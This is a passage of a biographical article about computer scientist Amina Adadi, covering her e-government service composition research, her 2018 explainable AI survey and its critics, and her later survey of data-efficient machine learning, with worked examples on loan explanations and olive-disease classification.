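# Amina Adadi, Moroccan computer scientist and explainable AI researcher

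## Research in Fez on combining government web services, 2014–2019

Amina Adadi is a Moroccan computer scientist who works on explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. She is known mainly for one survey of the field, Adadi and Berrada (2018), *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, which has 3,869 citations in the index Scinapse. The title refers to black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose steps in between are hard to follow.

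In her first papers, Adadi studied how the computer systems of separate government offices could answer a citizen's request together, without a programmer connecting them by hand for every kind of request. She did this work at Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah University in Fez between 2014 and 2019.

### Education and colleagues

Little is on record about Adadi's education. *Amina Adadi*, her page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, listed no doctoral thesis in July 2024, but this is weak evidence because the page also lacks three of her four papers on web services. The defence notice for a doctoral thesis in Fez, Amrani (2025), *Explainable Self-Supervised Deep Neural Network for Epileptic Seizure Detection and Localization*, lists her on the jury as an "MCH" (*maître de conférences habilité*) at the École Supérieure de Technologie in Meknes. This university grade requires a doctorate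 and then a habilitation, the qualification to direct research. She therefore has a doctorate, but neither source gives its year, subject, university or supervisor.

The web-service papers may well have come out of her doctoral work, because they cover a single project over several years and most have the same two senior co-authors. This is a guess, and co-authorship does not show that either man supervised her.

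Amina Adadi's work is harder to search for because Nouha Adadi, also a computer scientist in Fez, has written with three of the same co-authors about combining web services. One of Nouha Adadi's papers, Adadi, Berrada and colleagues (2014), *Multi-agent architecture for business modeling of web services composition based on WS2JADE*, appeared in the same journal and year as Amina Adadi's first. Nouha Adadi received her doctorate in Fez in 2018, according to the author biographies in Halim (2023), *Web service discovery approach*, but a catalogue that shortens first names to initials makes it easy to credit that degree to Amina Adadi. The notice for Amrani's thesis confirms that they are two people, because it lists both on the jury, one from Fez and one from Meknes.

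In 2019 Amina Adadi listed her affiliation as the Computer and Interdisciplinary Physics Laboratory (LIPI) at the university's École Normale Supérieure. Driss Chenouni, a physicist who received his doctorate from Montpellier in 1989, directed both the laboratory and the school when Halim published the biographies. Mohammed Berrada, Adadi's most frequent co-author, received his doctorate in computer science in Fez in 2008 and was a professor at the university's École Nationale des Sciences Appliquées by 2023.

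Bouchaib Bounabat, a co-author from outside Fez, is a professor at ENSIAS, the national school of computer science in Rabat, and has advised international bodies on information technology strategy. He has also studied how government information systems work together, including in Rhazale and Bounabat (2018), *A review of the governement information systems of organizational interoperability*. His only paper with Amina Adadi is her first with "government" in its title. He may have suggested applying the research to government, though nothing in print confirms it.

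### Four papers on one idea

A web service is a program that other programs can call over a network. For example, one might take an identity number and return a tax certificate. Many requests need more than one service. *Multi Agent Based Model for Web Service Composition* defines composition as creating a composite service, with new functionality, from simple existing ones. A programmer can do this by hand, but must redo the work whenever an office changes its system or a citizen wants something slightly different. Adadi and her co-authors combined several older techniques to try to automate it.

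In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. If the tax office stores a "fiscal identifier" and the commercial registry uses a "taxpayer number", an ontology can record that the two are the same thing. A semantic web service is described using the terms of an ontology, so other programs can work out what input it needs and what output it supplies.

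Another was the software agent, a program that pursues a goal with some independence and exchanges messages with other agents. The agents relied on AI planning. A planning program takes the current state, a goal, and a set of possible actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Web services fit this scheme because each service is an action, with its inputs as the conditions and its outputs as the effects.

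Adadi, Berrada and Chenouni published *A Multi-Agent Planning Architecture for Semantic Web Service Composition* in 2014. In 2015, with Bounabat, they applied the method to public administration in a conference paper, *Ontology based composition of e-Government services using AI Planning*. It presents WebGov, their ontology of public services, which covers the administration responsible for a service, the documents involved and the legislation that applies. They built WebGov with Methontology, an established method for constructing ontologies, so that they could start with basic concepts and add others later. *A phased two stages conceptual framework for Web service composition* (2018) gives the technical details of how the system matches services to a request and assembles a plan.

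*Artificial Intelligence based Composition for E-Government Services* (2019), the last paper on the government system, gives the fullest account of it. Adadi wrote it with Berrada and Nabil El Akkad, also of LIPI, for a conference in Kenitra. It reuses much of the 2015 abstract but changes the stated aim from providing "a platform" for discovering, composing and optimizing government services automatically to providing "a conceptual framework" for doing so.

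Elmaghraoui, Benhlima and Chiadmi, at the Mohammadia School of Engineers in Rabat, started from the same observation as Adadi's team in *A Framework for personalized and dynamic composition of E-government web services*, that a single online service often cannot meet a citizen's need but a combination can. Adadi and colleagues did not cite that framework in 2019. They made a fairly narrow claim to novelty, that to their knowledge no recent e-government project had used distributed planning algorithms together with ontologies in a multi-agent system. The Rabat framework does not necessarily contradict this, but it means that personalized composition of Moroccan government services was not a new goal.

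### One request through the 2019 system

Suppose a woman in Fez needs a business permit to open a bakery. The town hall will issue it only if she brings papers from three other offices. The case and its rules are invented, but they show what each part of the design is for.

| Service | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | identity number, shop address | tax number |
| Commercial registry | identity number, tax number | registration certificate |
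| Health office | shop address | hygiene certificate |
| Town hall | all three papers | business permit |

Adadi and colleagues arranged their system in four layers. The bottom layer, called the legacy system layer, is the software that each office already runs. The design does not require an office, such as the tax office, to replace or rewrite this software.

The ontology layer above it holds four ontologies. The domain ontology describes government concepts such as permits and certificates. The service ontology is a directory of what each office's services do, with much richer descriptions than an ordinary web service registry. The third ontology covers quality of service, and the fourth models the user, including her preferences.

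The composition layer contains the agents and combines the services. The communication layer above it gives citizens a single website, so they don't need to know, for example, that the registry requires a tax number first.

A user's request passes through four phases in the composition layer. In the analysis phase, the system translates the request, which may be vague or incomplete, into a precise description in the ontologies' terms. For example, "I want to open a bakery" has to become a request for a particular kind of permit for a food business at a given address.

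Planning comes next, in two steps. First, a matching algorithm searches the service and domain ontologies for all potentially useful services. Then a Planner agent coordinates a set of Manager agents, each representing one of those services, and together they build the plan. In the bakery case, the system starts with an identity number and an address, which are all the tax office and the health office need to begin. The registry has to wait for the tax number, and the town hall comes last. The system works out this order from the inputs and outputs in the table, so if the health office began to require a registration certificate, a new search would produce a new order.

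The result is still abstract because it specifies kinds of service rather than particular ones. The evaluation phase ranks the particular services available by quality of service. For example, if both a municipal laboratory and a private one may certify the bakery's hygiene, the system can choose the faster one. This phase is probably less useful in government than in commerce, because the law often allows only one office to issue a given document.

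In the execution phase, the system calls the chosen services in order and delivers the permit. Adadi and colleagues also wanted it to be self-healing, able to detect faults during execution and recover from them. They took the idea from autonomic computing, the study of systems that manage themselves. Self-healing matters here because a chain of four services fails if any one of them does.

### Learning from citizens' ratings

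Planning can combine services to meet a citizen's stated request but cannot discover her unstated preferences, so Adadi and colleagues proposed adding a "recommendation layer" that would use reinforcement learning. In this kind of machine learning, a program isn't told the right action in advance. It tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The researchers chose the technique because personalization has no fixed end point, only a reward to maximize, which citizens would set through their ratings.

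Bakery owners might, for instance, give consistently better ratings when the system books the hygiene inspection before it starts the tax paperwork. The recommendation layer could then favour that order in later plans, while a separate composition layer would still ensure that every plan is formally correct. This separation is sensible because an applicant whose permit the town hall rightly refuses may well leave a bad rating, and a system that learned only from ratings could start to favour plans that please applicants but break the rules.

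The authors only sketched this idea. They did not define the states, actions or reward, ran no experiment, and called the layer a starting point for possible future work. In practice, most people open a bakery once, if at all, so the program would get very few ratings from any one citizen and would have to learn mainly from other citizens' preferences.

### An evaluation by the designers

Adadi and colleagues evaluated their own design against criteria from the literature on service composition. They announced five criteria but listed four, and rated how fully the design met each one.

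| Criterion | What it means | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Services and requests can be described in fine detail | High |
| Interoperability | Different offices' systems can work together | High |
| Transparency | The user does not see the complexity of the process | High |
| Adaptivity | The system adjusts to new requirements and situations | Medium |

The ratings concern the design on paper. The proof-of-concept prototype was unfinished, and the authors had not yet implemented the government scenarios they planned to use for extensive testing. They reported no trial with citizens or civil servants, no timings, and no comparison with a rival system. Interoperability, for example, got its high rating because the design includes ontologies and a decentralized system of agents. These are reasonable ways to achieve it, but it remained unknown whether two Moroccan offices could exchange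 a certificate this way.

The criteria also have an odd omission. The authors objected that existing evaluations ignored the special requirements of government, including security and the preservation of public trust, but they made neither a criterion of its own. Adaptivity got the lower rating because the system could not yet learn from experience, and the authors took this as support for adding the recommendation layer. The rating does identify something the system lacked, but it does not test whether the layer would work.

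The high rating for transparency may mislead readers who know Adadi through explainable AI, where the word has nearly the opposite meaning. In the 2019 paper, a transparent system is one that people can use without noticing its machinery. The authors wrote that the citizen is "shielded from the complexities of the background composition process". This usage is long-established and accepted in computing. In explainable AI, transparency means exposing how a system reaches its results. Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, describe the field's aim as bringing transparency and intelligibility into the way AI systems make decisions.

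The difference would matter to the bakery owner if the system refused her application. It could refuse her without explanation and still be fully transparent in the first sense. To be transparent in the second, it would have to show her the reason, for example that the health office had no inspection on file for her address. The planner could do this fairly easily because its plan is a readable list of named services with known inputs and outputs. This is harder with a large neural network, because even its designers cannot easily tell why it gave a particular answer. Adadi and Berrada knew both senses of the word when they went to Kenitra. In their survey the year before, they had recommended explainable AI as a way to improve the "trust and transparency" of AI systems.

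## The 2018 survey of explainable AI and how it was received

Adadi and Berrada published their survey in the journal *IEEE Access* on 16 September 2018. They do not seem to have explained in print why they moved from web services to explainable AI. The closest the survey comes to giving a reason is its description of a field that had suddenly become busy.

Adadi and Berrada named two groups as the most prominent in the field. One worked for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which had started an explainable AI programme in 2017 with eleven projects. Its researchers mostly wanted to explain the complicated pattern-recognition models that security work requires. The other was FAT* (fairness, accountability and transparency), a community of academics, including lawyers and social scientists, who cared more about the social and commercial effects of automated decisions. Its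 February 2018 conference drew more than 500 participants. Companies were also involved, and the credit-scoring firm FICO was running a public contest for models that were both accurate and explainable.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, less than four months before the survey appeared. Adadi and Berrada wrote that it contained a "right to explanation", which is a generous reading, because the final text requires explanations only in very limited circumstances.

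Several surveys of the subject already existed, but Adadi and Berrada thought each covered only part of it. They complained that the most thorough one, on methods for explaining black boxes, ignored how to evaluate explanations and was too technical to give a quick overview. They offered theirs as an "entry point" for researchers and practitioners, which is probably a major reason people cite it so widely.

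### How they chose and sorted the papers

The two authors searched preprints and six databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar, for work from 2004 to 2018. They combined words such as "interpretable", "black box" and "comprehensible" with terms for AI or for particular techniques, such as "classifier" and "decision tree". They also used snowballing, following a paper's references back to older work and its citations forward to newer work. This gave them 381 papers.

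They discussed only some of these in detail, favouring papers that had many citations or covered a topic well. This is a sensible way to introduce a field, though it puts recent papers at a disadvantage because there has been little time for others to cite them.

Adadi and Berrada sorted the literature along four "axes". The first covers methods of explanation, the second how to measure an explanation's quality, and the third how people understand explanations. They titled the fourth "Explain or Predict", after the tension between understanding a model and getting accurate predictions from it.

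Adadi and Mohammed Berrada found no agreed definition of explainable AI, and treated the name as a label for a broad effort to make AI more transparent. They found that researchers also used "interpretable", "understandable" and "intelligible" loosely. They argued that none of these words was precise enough to formalize, because what counts as understandable depends on the user's expertise and preferences.

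### Reasons to explain, and Norvig's doubt

The survey gives four reasons for wanting explanations, though Adadi and Berrada admitted that these overlap. The first is to justify a decision, especially an unexpected one, to the person it affects. The second is control, because engineers who understand a system's behaviour can find its flaws sooner. The third is improvement, because engineers can improve a model more easily if they know why it produced a given output. The fourth is discovery. The program AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go far better than any human, so it must have learned strategies that human players would like to know. Adadi and Berrada hoped explainable models might one day teach people hidden laws of biology, chemistry and physics.

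Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, was less convinced of the value of explanations. In a talk in Sydney, reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said psychologists have found that people make a decision first and produce a reason only when asked, and that this reason "may not be the true explanation". He expected machine learning to end up working the same way, with one system trained to give answers and a second trained to explain them.

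Norvig gave the example of a bank that turns down a loan applicant and tells him he had too little collateral. That may be the real reason, or the system may have rejected him because of his skin colour, and he can't tell which from the explanation. Someone who looks at the system's decisions across many different cases can detect the bias. Norvig still thought explanations were good to have, but he wanted other checks as well.

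Adadi and Berrada concluded from this that explainability is important but not always necessary. They added that it takes a lot of resources, both to build into a system and to use, a point that *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a later survey of surveys, also makes. In their view, the need for explanation depends on how opaque the system is and how much error its field of use can tolerate. A system that picks advertisements needs little explanation because a bad pick does almost no harm, while one that diagnoses disease needs much more.

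This is a useful rule, but it doesn't answer Norvig's stronger objection, that an explanation may be false. It also doesn't specify whose losses count. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses one customer, while the applicant may lose a house. A bank that considered only its own losses would explain too little, which is one argument for legal requirements. According to the survey, lenders have to give borrowers "reason codes" for a refusal, and the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian were working on ways to get them from AI-based scores.

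Norvig's alternative also has a gap, since an applicant can see only her own refusal, not thousands of other decisions. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people regard automated decisions, participants saw explanations as a basis for challenging a result. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

### The kinds of explanation

Adadi and Berrada classified explanation methods in three ways, first by the complexity of the model. An intrinsically interpretable model is simple enough for people to understand directly. Two of their examples are Bayesian Rule Lists, which consist of a short series of if-then rules, and SLIM, a method for building scoring systems that add up small whole numbers. A bank using such a system could give two points for a steady job, subtract three for a missed payment, and lend to anyone above a certain total, and applicants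 could check the sum themselves.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate technique applied after a model is trained. Adadi and Berrada thought intrinsically interpretable models were sufficient as long as they were accurate and had reasonably few parts. They expected harder prediction problems to require complex models, and therefore post-hoc explanations.

Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a bank model's rejection of a particular applicant, and a global one covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how it treats income across all applicants. Global explanations suit decisions about whole populations, and the survey gives trends in drug consumption as an example. Such explanations are hard to produce for models with many parameters, so researchers have mostly used local explanations for deep neural networks.

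The last distinction is between model-specific methods, which work with only one type of model, and model-agnostic methods, which work with any. Model-specific methods rely on a model's internal structure. They tend to describe the model more accurately, but they restrict which models a bank can choose. With a model-agnostic method, the bank could replace its model and keep the method. Most of the papers in the survey were about model-agnostic methods, which Adadi and Berrada divided into four groups.

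| Group | How it works | Example for a bank's loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Plots or approximates the relation between inputs and outputs | A curve of the average score at each income |
| Knowledge extraction | Derives rules from a neural network, or trains a simpler model to imitate it | "Refuse if income is under 25,000 and there is a missed payment" |
| Influence methods | Change an input or an internal part and measure the effect | Scrambling the job histories makes predictions much worse |
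| Example-based explanation | Selects or constructs informative cases | A similar applicant who got the loan |

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input, so it can hide opposing effects. If extra income raised employees' scores and lowered those of self-employed applicants, the two effects could cancel out and leave a flat line, as if income did not matter. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

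The survey's classification is imprecise in places. Adadi and Berrada put layer-wise relevance propagation among the model-agnostic methods, but this method works by passing a prediction back through the layers of a neural network, so it cannot explain a model that has no layers.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score each loan application between 0 and 1, and lends at 0.50 or above. A woman who earns 30,000 a year scores 0.44, so the bank refuses her. The network is too complicated for anyone at the bank to tell why she got that score.

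The bank could use a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. The best-known method of this kind is LIME. A program makes up many applicants who differ slightly from her, with a little more income, say, or a little less debt, and gets the network's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to these scores, giving more weight to the invented applicants who resemble her most. In this case the formula shows that each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score. She was 0.06 short, so she would have needed 3,000 more:

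$$0.44 + 3 \times 0.02 = 0.50$$

The bank could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. A program tries altered versions of her application on the network until one is approved, and reports that she would have got the loan with an income of 33,000. This doesn't explain how the network works, but it may well be what she most wants to know. Some participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* were frustrated by the thought of a low credit score with no advice on how to raise it. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* points out that explanations of this type have to concern something the person can change, so it wouldn't help to tell her that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger.

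The two explanations agree here because the network's scores happen to rise in a straight line between 30,000 and 33,000. Adadi and Berrada warned that a simple surrogate has no theoretical guarantee of representing the complex model. Suppose the network added 0.02 to the score for each extra 1,000 of income up to 32,000, but only 0.01 after that. At 33,000 she would score 0.49, and the bank would refuse her again. A surrogate fitted to incomes between 29,000 and 31,000 would miss this change because the network matches the formula in that range. The counterfactual search would find the right figure, 34,000, because it tests each answer on the network itself.

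A surrogate can also predict the scores well but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose the network ignores income and scores applicants by postal district. If the bank fits a surrogate to its past applicants and leaves out the district, income will appear to raise the score in the formula, because richer people tend to live in the districts that score well. The woman could then earn 3,000 more without improving her score. Norvig had a similar worry about the collateral.

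### Testing whether explanations work

Adadi and Berrada found that few researchers had worked on evaluating explanations. They recommended a scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which has three kinds of test. In the most realistic, experts use the explanations in their real work. For the loan model, loan officers could try to catch the network's mistakes with and without the explanations. A cheaper test uses lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting what the network will decide. The cheapest involves no people and might measure how often a surrogate agrees with the network. It makes most sense when earlier experiments have shown that people can understand that type of explanation.

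One experiment in the survey shows why tests with people matter. The researchers varied how many inputs a model had and whether participants could see its workings. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not trust it significantly more, and their own predictions were not significantly more accurate. If this holds generally, the bank's loan officers might understand a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

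The survey's third axis concerns the people who receive explanations. For this part, Adadi and Berrada relied on a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a bank refused a loan instead of granting it. They want one or two causes, and a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. Counterfactual explanations fit quite well with people's interest in alternatives and their preference for few causes. Adadi and Berrada found that the field made little use of such research and that developers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

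Later work has clarified the problem but has not produced a standard test. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, found no consensus on how to assess the quality of an explanation. A single measure may not be possible, because people want different things from an explanation. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), researchers asked experts and ordinary users which properties mattered in different situations. In one situation, the experts valued compactness while the users valued personalization. One participant was willing to accept an explanation less faithful to the model if it was easier to understand, which might suit a newcomer but would serve someone planning an appeal poorly.

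A group of specialists led by Longo (2024) published a manifesto listing 28 open problems in explainable AI. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reviews evidence that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether an output is correct, and that they can do harm by making people more confident in a system without making their judgements more accurate. That is a problem for anyone who offers explanations mainly to increase trust, as the survey sometimes does.

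### Citations and critics

Scinapse had counted thousands of citations of the survey by April 2026, but the count shows little about what readers took from it. Many readers seem to have wanted its general framework. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) summarizes the survey's four reasons for explaining, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, lists the same four. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still cites the survey for a definition of the field.

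Carvalho and colleagues borrowed more heavily from the survey. They cited Adadi and Berrada on how explainability relates to interpretability, and the two papers' abstracts share the phrase "the shift towards a more algorithmic society". Adadi and Berrada had said that explainable AI draws on data science, machine learning, the human sciences and the study of human-computer interaction. Carvalho and colleagues gave nearly the same list, but counted machine learning as part of data science.

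Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known criticism of post-hoc explanation in 2019. She argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions such as parole and use interpretable models instead. In her view, an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income.

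Adadi and Berrada described with approval two interpretable models that Rudin had helped to develop, Bayesian Rule Lists and SLIM. But they presented the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a general obstacle to such models, while Rudin thought the trade-off was mostly a myth. The disagreement is largely about how often a simple model can match a complex one. Rudin's case looks strong for the loan, which involves perhaps a dozen meaningful quantities, and the bank should at least try a simple model first. Her case is weaker for recognizing objects in photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing. An imperfect explanation can also be useful to an engineer looking for faults, who can test it against the model in a way that a refused applicant usually can't.

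The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) raise a related objection. They call the usual explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because the algorithms produce their reasons after the fact, and they consider such algorithms often of very little value to legislators.

In the survey's abstract, Adadi and Berrada reported that explainable AI was recognized as "the sine qua non" for AI to keep making steady progress without disruption. This claim, one of the survey's larger ones, has not held up well. AI has since advanced very quickly, although the most capable models are still largely opaque. Explanation may still prove necessary for using them safely or fairly.

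### Explainable recommendations

In 2019 Adadi returned to the subject in a paper with Amina Samih on explainable recommender systems. A recommender system uses a person's profile to suggest things they may like, such as films, books or trips. The topic is slightly surprising because a bad film suggestion wastes only an evening, and by the survey's own rule such systems have little need of explanation.

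The better argument for explaining recommendations is that explanations give users more control. If a woman learns that a website suggested a horror film because she had watched three others, she may realize that her brother has been using her account, and can remove those films from her history. The recommendation layer that Adadi proposed for government services in the same year could have used such explanations, since it too would have had to predict what people wanted.

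Samih continued working on the topic at Abdelmalek Essaadi University in Tangier, with different co-authors. *ExMrec2vec* (Samih, Ghadi and Fennan, 2021) presents an explainable film recommender based on Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

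## The move to Meknes, and work on small datasets and education

Adadi moved from Fez to Moulay Ismail University, in the nearby city of Meknes, between 2019 and early 2021. In 2019 she still gave the Fez laboratory as her address. The earliest known paper with the new address is her *A survey on data-efficient algorithms in big data era* (2021), which she submitted in November 2020. It lists her in the ISIC research team of the university's L2MI laboratory. No published source gives a reason for the move.

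Her school in Meknes, the École Supérieure de Technologie, is part of Moulay Ismail University. After the move she wrote two reviews with Mohammed Lahmer, one on AI research about COVID-19 and one on education. She was still in Meknes in November 2025, when she sat on the jury for Amrani's thesis, but it is unclear whether she still belongs to the same laboratory. There seem to be no interviews with her or recordings of her talks online in English or French.

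### Why she thought data hunger was a problem

The 2021 survey covers data-efficient learning, machine learning that gets good results with few training examples or little human labelling. It is the only paper Adadi has written alone and has 173 citations in 2025 data, according to *Adadi, Amina*, her entry on a site that ranks researchers.

Adadi began with examples of how much data some famous AI systems had needed. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, learned from more than 38 million Go positions. The image classifier ResNet used about 1.2 million labelled pictures from the ImageNet collection. Google's chatbot Meena trained on 341 gigabytes of text, equivalent to roughly 341,000 books.

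Most people who want to use machine learning have far less. Suppose a cooperative of olive growers near Meknes wants a program that recognizes peacock spot, a fungal disease, from photographs of leaves. An agronomist has labelled 200 photographs as healthy or diseased. Whether 200 is enough depends partly on how complicated the program is, and Adadi used a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant to explain why. It concerns a program that chooses one rule from a finite set $H$ and picks one that fits all its training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule will be wrong on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

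$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If there are a million possible rules, and the growers want to be 95% sure of an error rate of at most 10%, then 169 photographs are enough. For an error rate of at most 1%, they need 1,682. A model with 1,000 on-off settings has $2^{1000}$ possible rules, which raises the number of photographs needed for the 10% error rate to 6,962. Neural networks often have millions of settings.

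Adadi concluded that more complex models and lower error rates "absolutely" require more data. The theorem only gives a number of examples that is always enough, and large networks often need far fewer. But the experiments she cited do support the general trend, with accuracy rising as data grows and then levelling off.

She thought that collecting more data, the obvious remedy, was often too expensive or impossible. Labelling a tumour takes a doctor's time, whereas almost anyone can label pictures of cats and dogs. Privacy rules limit access to personal records. Some events, such as earthquakes or the first cases of a new disease, are too rare to provide many examples.

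She also doubted that more data would be enough to keep AI improving. Norvig, the sceptic about explanations, had said of Google, "We don't have better algorithms. We just have more data." In response, she cited the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who argued that a program needs some knowledge beyond its data to generalize, and research in which standard object-detection programs often got worse with additional data. Her doubts now look at least partly wrong, because much of the progress since 2021 has come from training larger models on more data.

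Her other argument compared algorithms with people. A self-driving car may have to crash into a tree thousands of times in simulation before it learns not to, Adadi wrote, while a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing. But a learner driver already has years of experience with solid objects. Adadi made a similar point when she wrote that a colt can walk within hours of birth because it relies on innate mechanisms, and that children learn quickly because they build on what they already know. The comparison is therefore mainly an argument for giving algorithms something to start from.

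### Four strategies for 200 photographs

Adadi sorted the available remedies into four strategies. To illustrate them, suppose the olive growers also have 5,000 unlabelled photographs.

They could start with non-supervised methods, which need few labels or none. In self-training, the program learns from the 200 labelled photographs and then predicts labels for the other 5,000. It adds its most confident predictions, perhaps 1,500, to its training set and trains again. But it may train on its own mistakes. If most of the diseased leaves among the 200 happened to be wet, the program might label every wet leaf as diseased, and each round would strengthen the error. Adadi reported that many studies had found that unlabelled data can make results worse.

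Self-supervised learning avoids guessed labels by setting a task whose answers are already in the data. The program could cover a patch of each of the 5,000 photographs and learn to fill it in. To do this well, it has to learn what leaves look like, and it may then need only the 200 labels to learn which are sick.

Adadi put reinforcement learning in the same group because it doesn't need an existing dataset, but it fits awkwardly there because it can need a lot of experience. PILCO, a method for controlling robots, learned from only about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of experience. But AlphaGo Zero, which she gave as another example, played millions of games against itself. She acknowledged that deep reinforcement learning may need even more data than ordinary supervised learning. Reinforcement learning wouldn't help the growers in any case, because their program has no actions to try out.

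Data augmentation creates artificial training data. The growers could flip each photograph, rotate it and vary its brightness to turn 200 photographs into 2,000. The labels remain correct because a diseased leaf is still diseased when it is upside down. But somebody has to know which changes are safe. If yellowing is a symptom, shifting colours at random will obscure it.

A more elaborate augmentation method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network generates photographs and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other gradually makes the generated photographs more realistic. GANs need a lot of training data themselves, so Adadi warned that they may be impractical for anyone who starts with very little. With 200 photographs, flipping and rotating them is probably better.

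The growers could also transfer knowledge from a task with plenty of data. They could take a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures and adjust it with their 200, which is called fine-tuning. The network can already detect edges, textures and round shapes, so it has much less to learn. This works only if the two tasks are similar enough. An unsuitable first task can make the second harder to learn, a problem known as negative transfer.

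Adadi discussed several variations on transfer. Multi-task learning trains a model on related problems together, such as diseases of olives and of vines, so that examples of each help it with the other. In lifelong learning, the model learns problems one after another, and the main difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a new olive disease next season loses its ability to recognize peacock spot. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Most of these methods assume that the new task resembles the practice ones, which she considered a major weakness.

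The last strategy in the survey's abstract is to alter data-hungry algorithms so that they depend less on the number of examples. Nearly all of Adadi's discussion of it concerns hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs reason with written rules and facts. The agronomist could supply a rule that a dark round spot with a yellow ring means peacock spot. The network would then only have to learn to find spots and rings, which should take fewer examples than learning to recognize the disease from scratch. Adadi cited a hybrid system that answered questions about pictures and performed well after training on little data.

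Such a program could also show the growers why it had classified a leaf as diseased, which connects this strategy with her earlier work on explanation. But the strategy requires somebody to know the rule, and for many tasks, such as recognizing a friend's face, nobody can write one down.

### Combining the strategies

Adadi found that researchers who combined strategies mostly paired augmentation with transfer, and she wanted them to try more varied combinations. The olive growers could use all four. They would start with a network trained on ImageNet, adapt it to leaves with the 5,000 unlabelled photographs, and fine-tune it on altered copies of the 200 labelled ones. They could then use the program to predict labels for the unlabelled photographs, and apply the agronomist's rule to reject predictions that contradict it, such as "diseased" for a leaf with no spot. That would catch some of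 the early mistakes that ruin self-training.

Adadi noted that combining data augmentation methods on a very small dataset can increase overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its few original examples and does badly on new ones.

The growers would also struggle to tell whether a method had worked. If they keep back 50 of their 200 photographs for testing and the program gets 45 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A method that got 42 right might be better. Adadi complained that very few studies compared techniques, and wrote that without proper measures nobody could objectively justify choosing one over another. Her survey can't show which technique is better either, since she ran no experiments. She also didn't describe how she had searched for papers, although she and Berrada had done so in 2018.

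She hoped psychology would suggest better methods. Small children seem to have a basic grasp of physics and social rules, whether learned or innate, and she thought researchers should investigate how to give machines something similar.

### What pretrained models have changed

Large pretrained models have since made transfer the usual way to work with little data. A user can often describe a disease to such a model in words, show it a few photographs and ask it to classify the next one, so the olive growers might not need to train a model themselves. This has greatly eased Adadi's worry about the number of labels each new task requires. Her comparison with human learning still holds, because developers train the largest models on far more text than Meena, which was itself trained on more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

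Labels still matter in specialized fields. For her thesis, Amrani pretrained a network on unlabelled recordings of brain activity, then trained it to detect seizures with only 30% of the labelled recordings. Its performance stayed above 90% on two public datasets and above 82% on a third, from newborns. Because she built the network for a single purpose, her results are little evidence about the largest general models, but they support Adadi's case for self-supervision. Specialists still had to label that 30% and the recordings used for testing. Pretraining also can't do much about privacy rules or diseases so rare that hardly any recordings of them exist.

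### Predicting how students will do

Adadi had listed education among the fields prone to shortages of data. In 2023 she, Nabila Sghir and Lahmer published a review of predictive learning analytics, in which researchers use marks, online activity and other records to forecast outcomes such as whether students will pass a course, drop out or graduate, so that teachers can help them in time.

Sghir, Adadi and Lahmer reviewed articles on higher education from 2012 to 2022. They selected the articles under PRISMA, guidelines that require reviewers to report where they searched, what they excluded and why. This procedure was stricter than the one Adadi had followed in either of her large surveys. They examined which outcomes researchers most often predict, which information about students they use, how the two are related, and how researchers build and evaluate their models.

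Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a model predicts which students will fail. Suppose 45 of the 300 students on a programming course are going to fail. A model flags 60 students, of whom 30 would have failed, and misses the other 15. It has made 45 mistakes, so its accuracy is 85%. A model that never flagged anyone would have the same accuracy but would be useless. A university therefore also needs to know how many of the failing students a model finds and how many of the students it flags would have passed.

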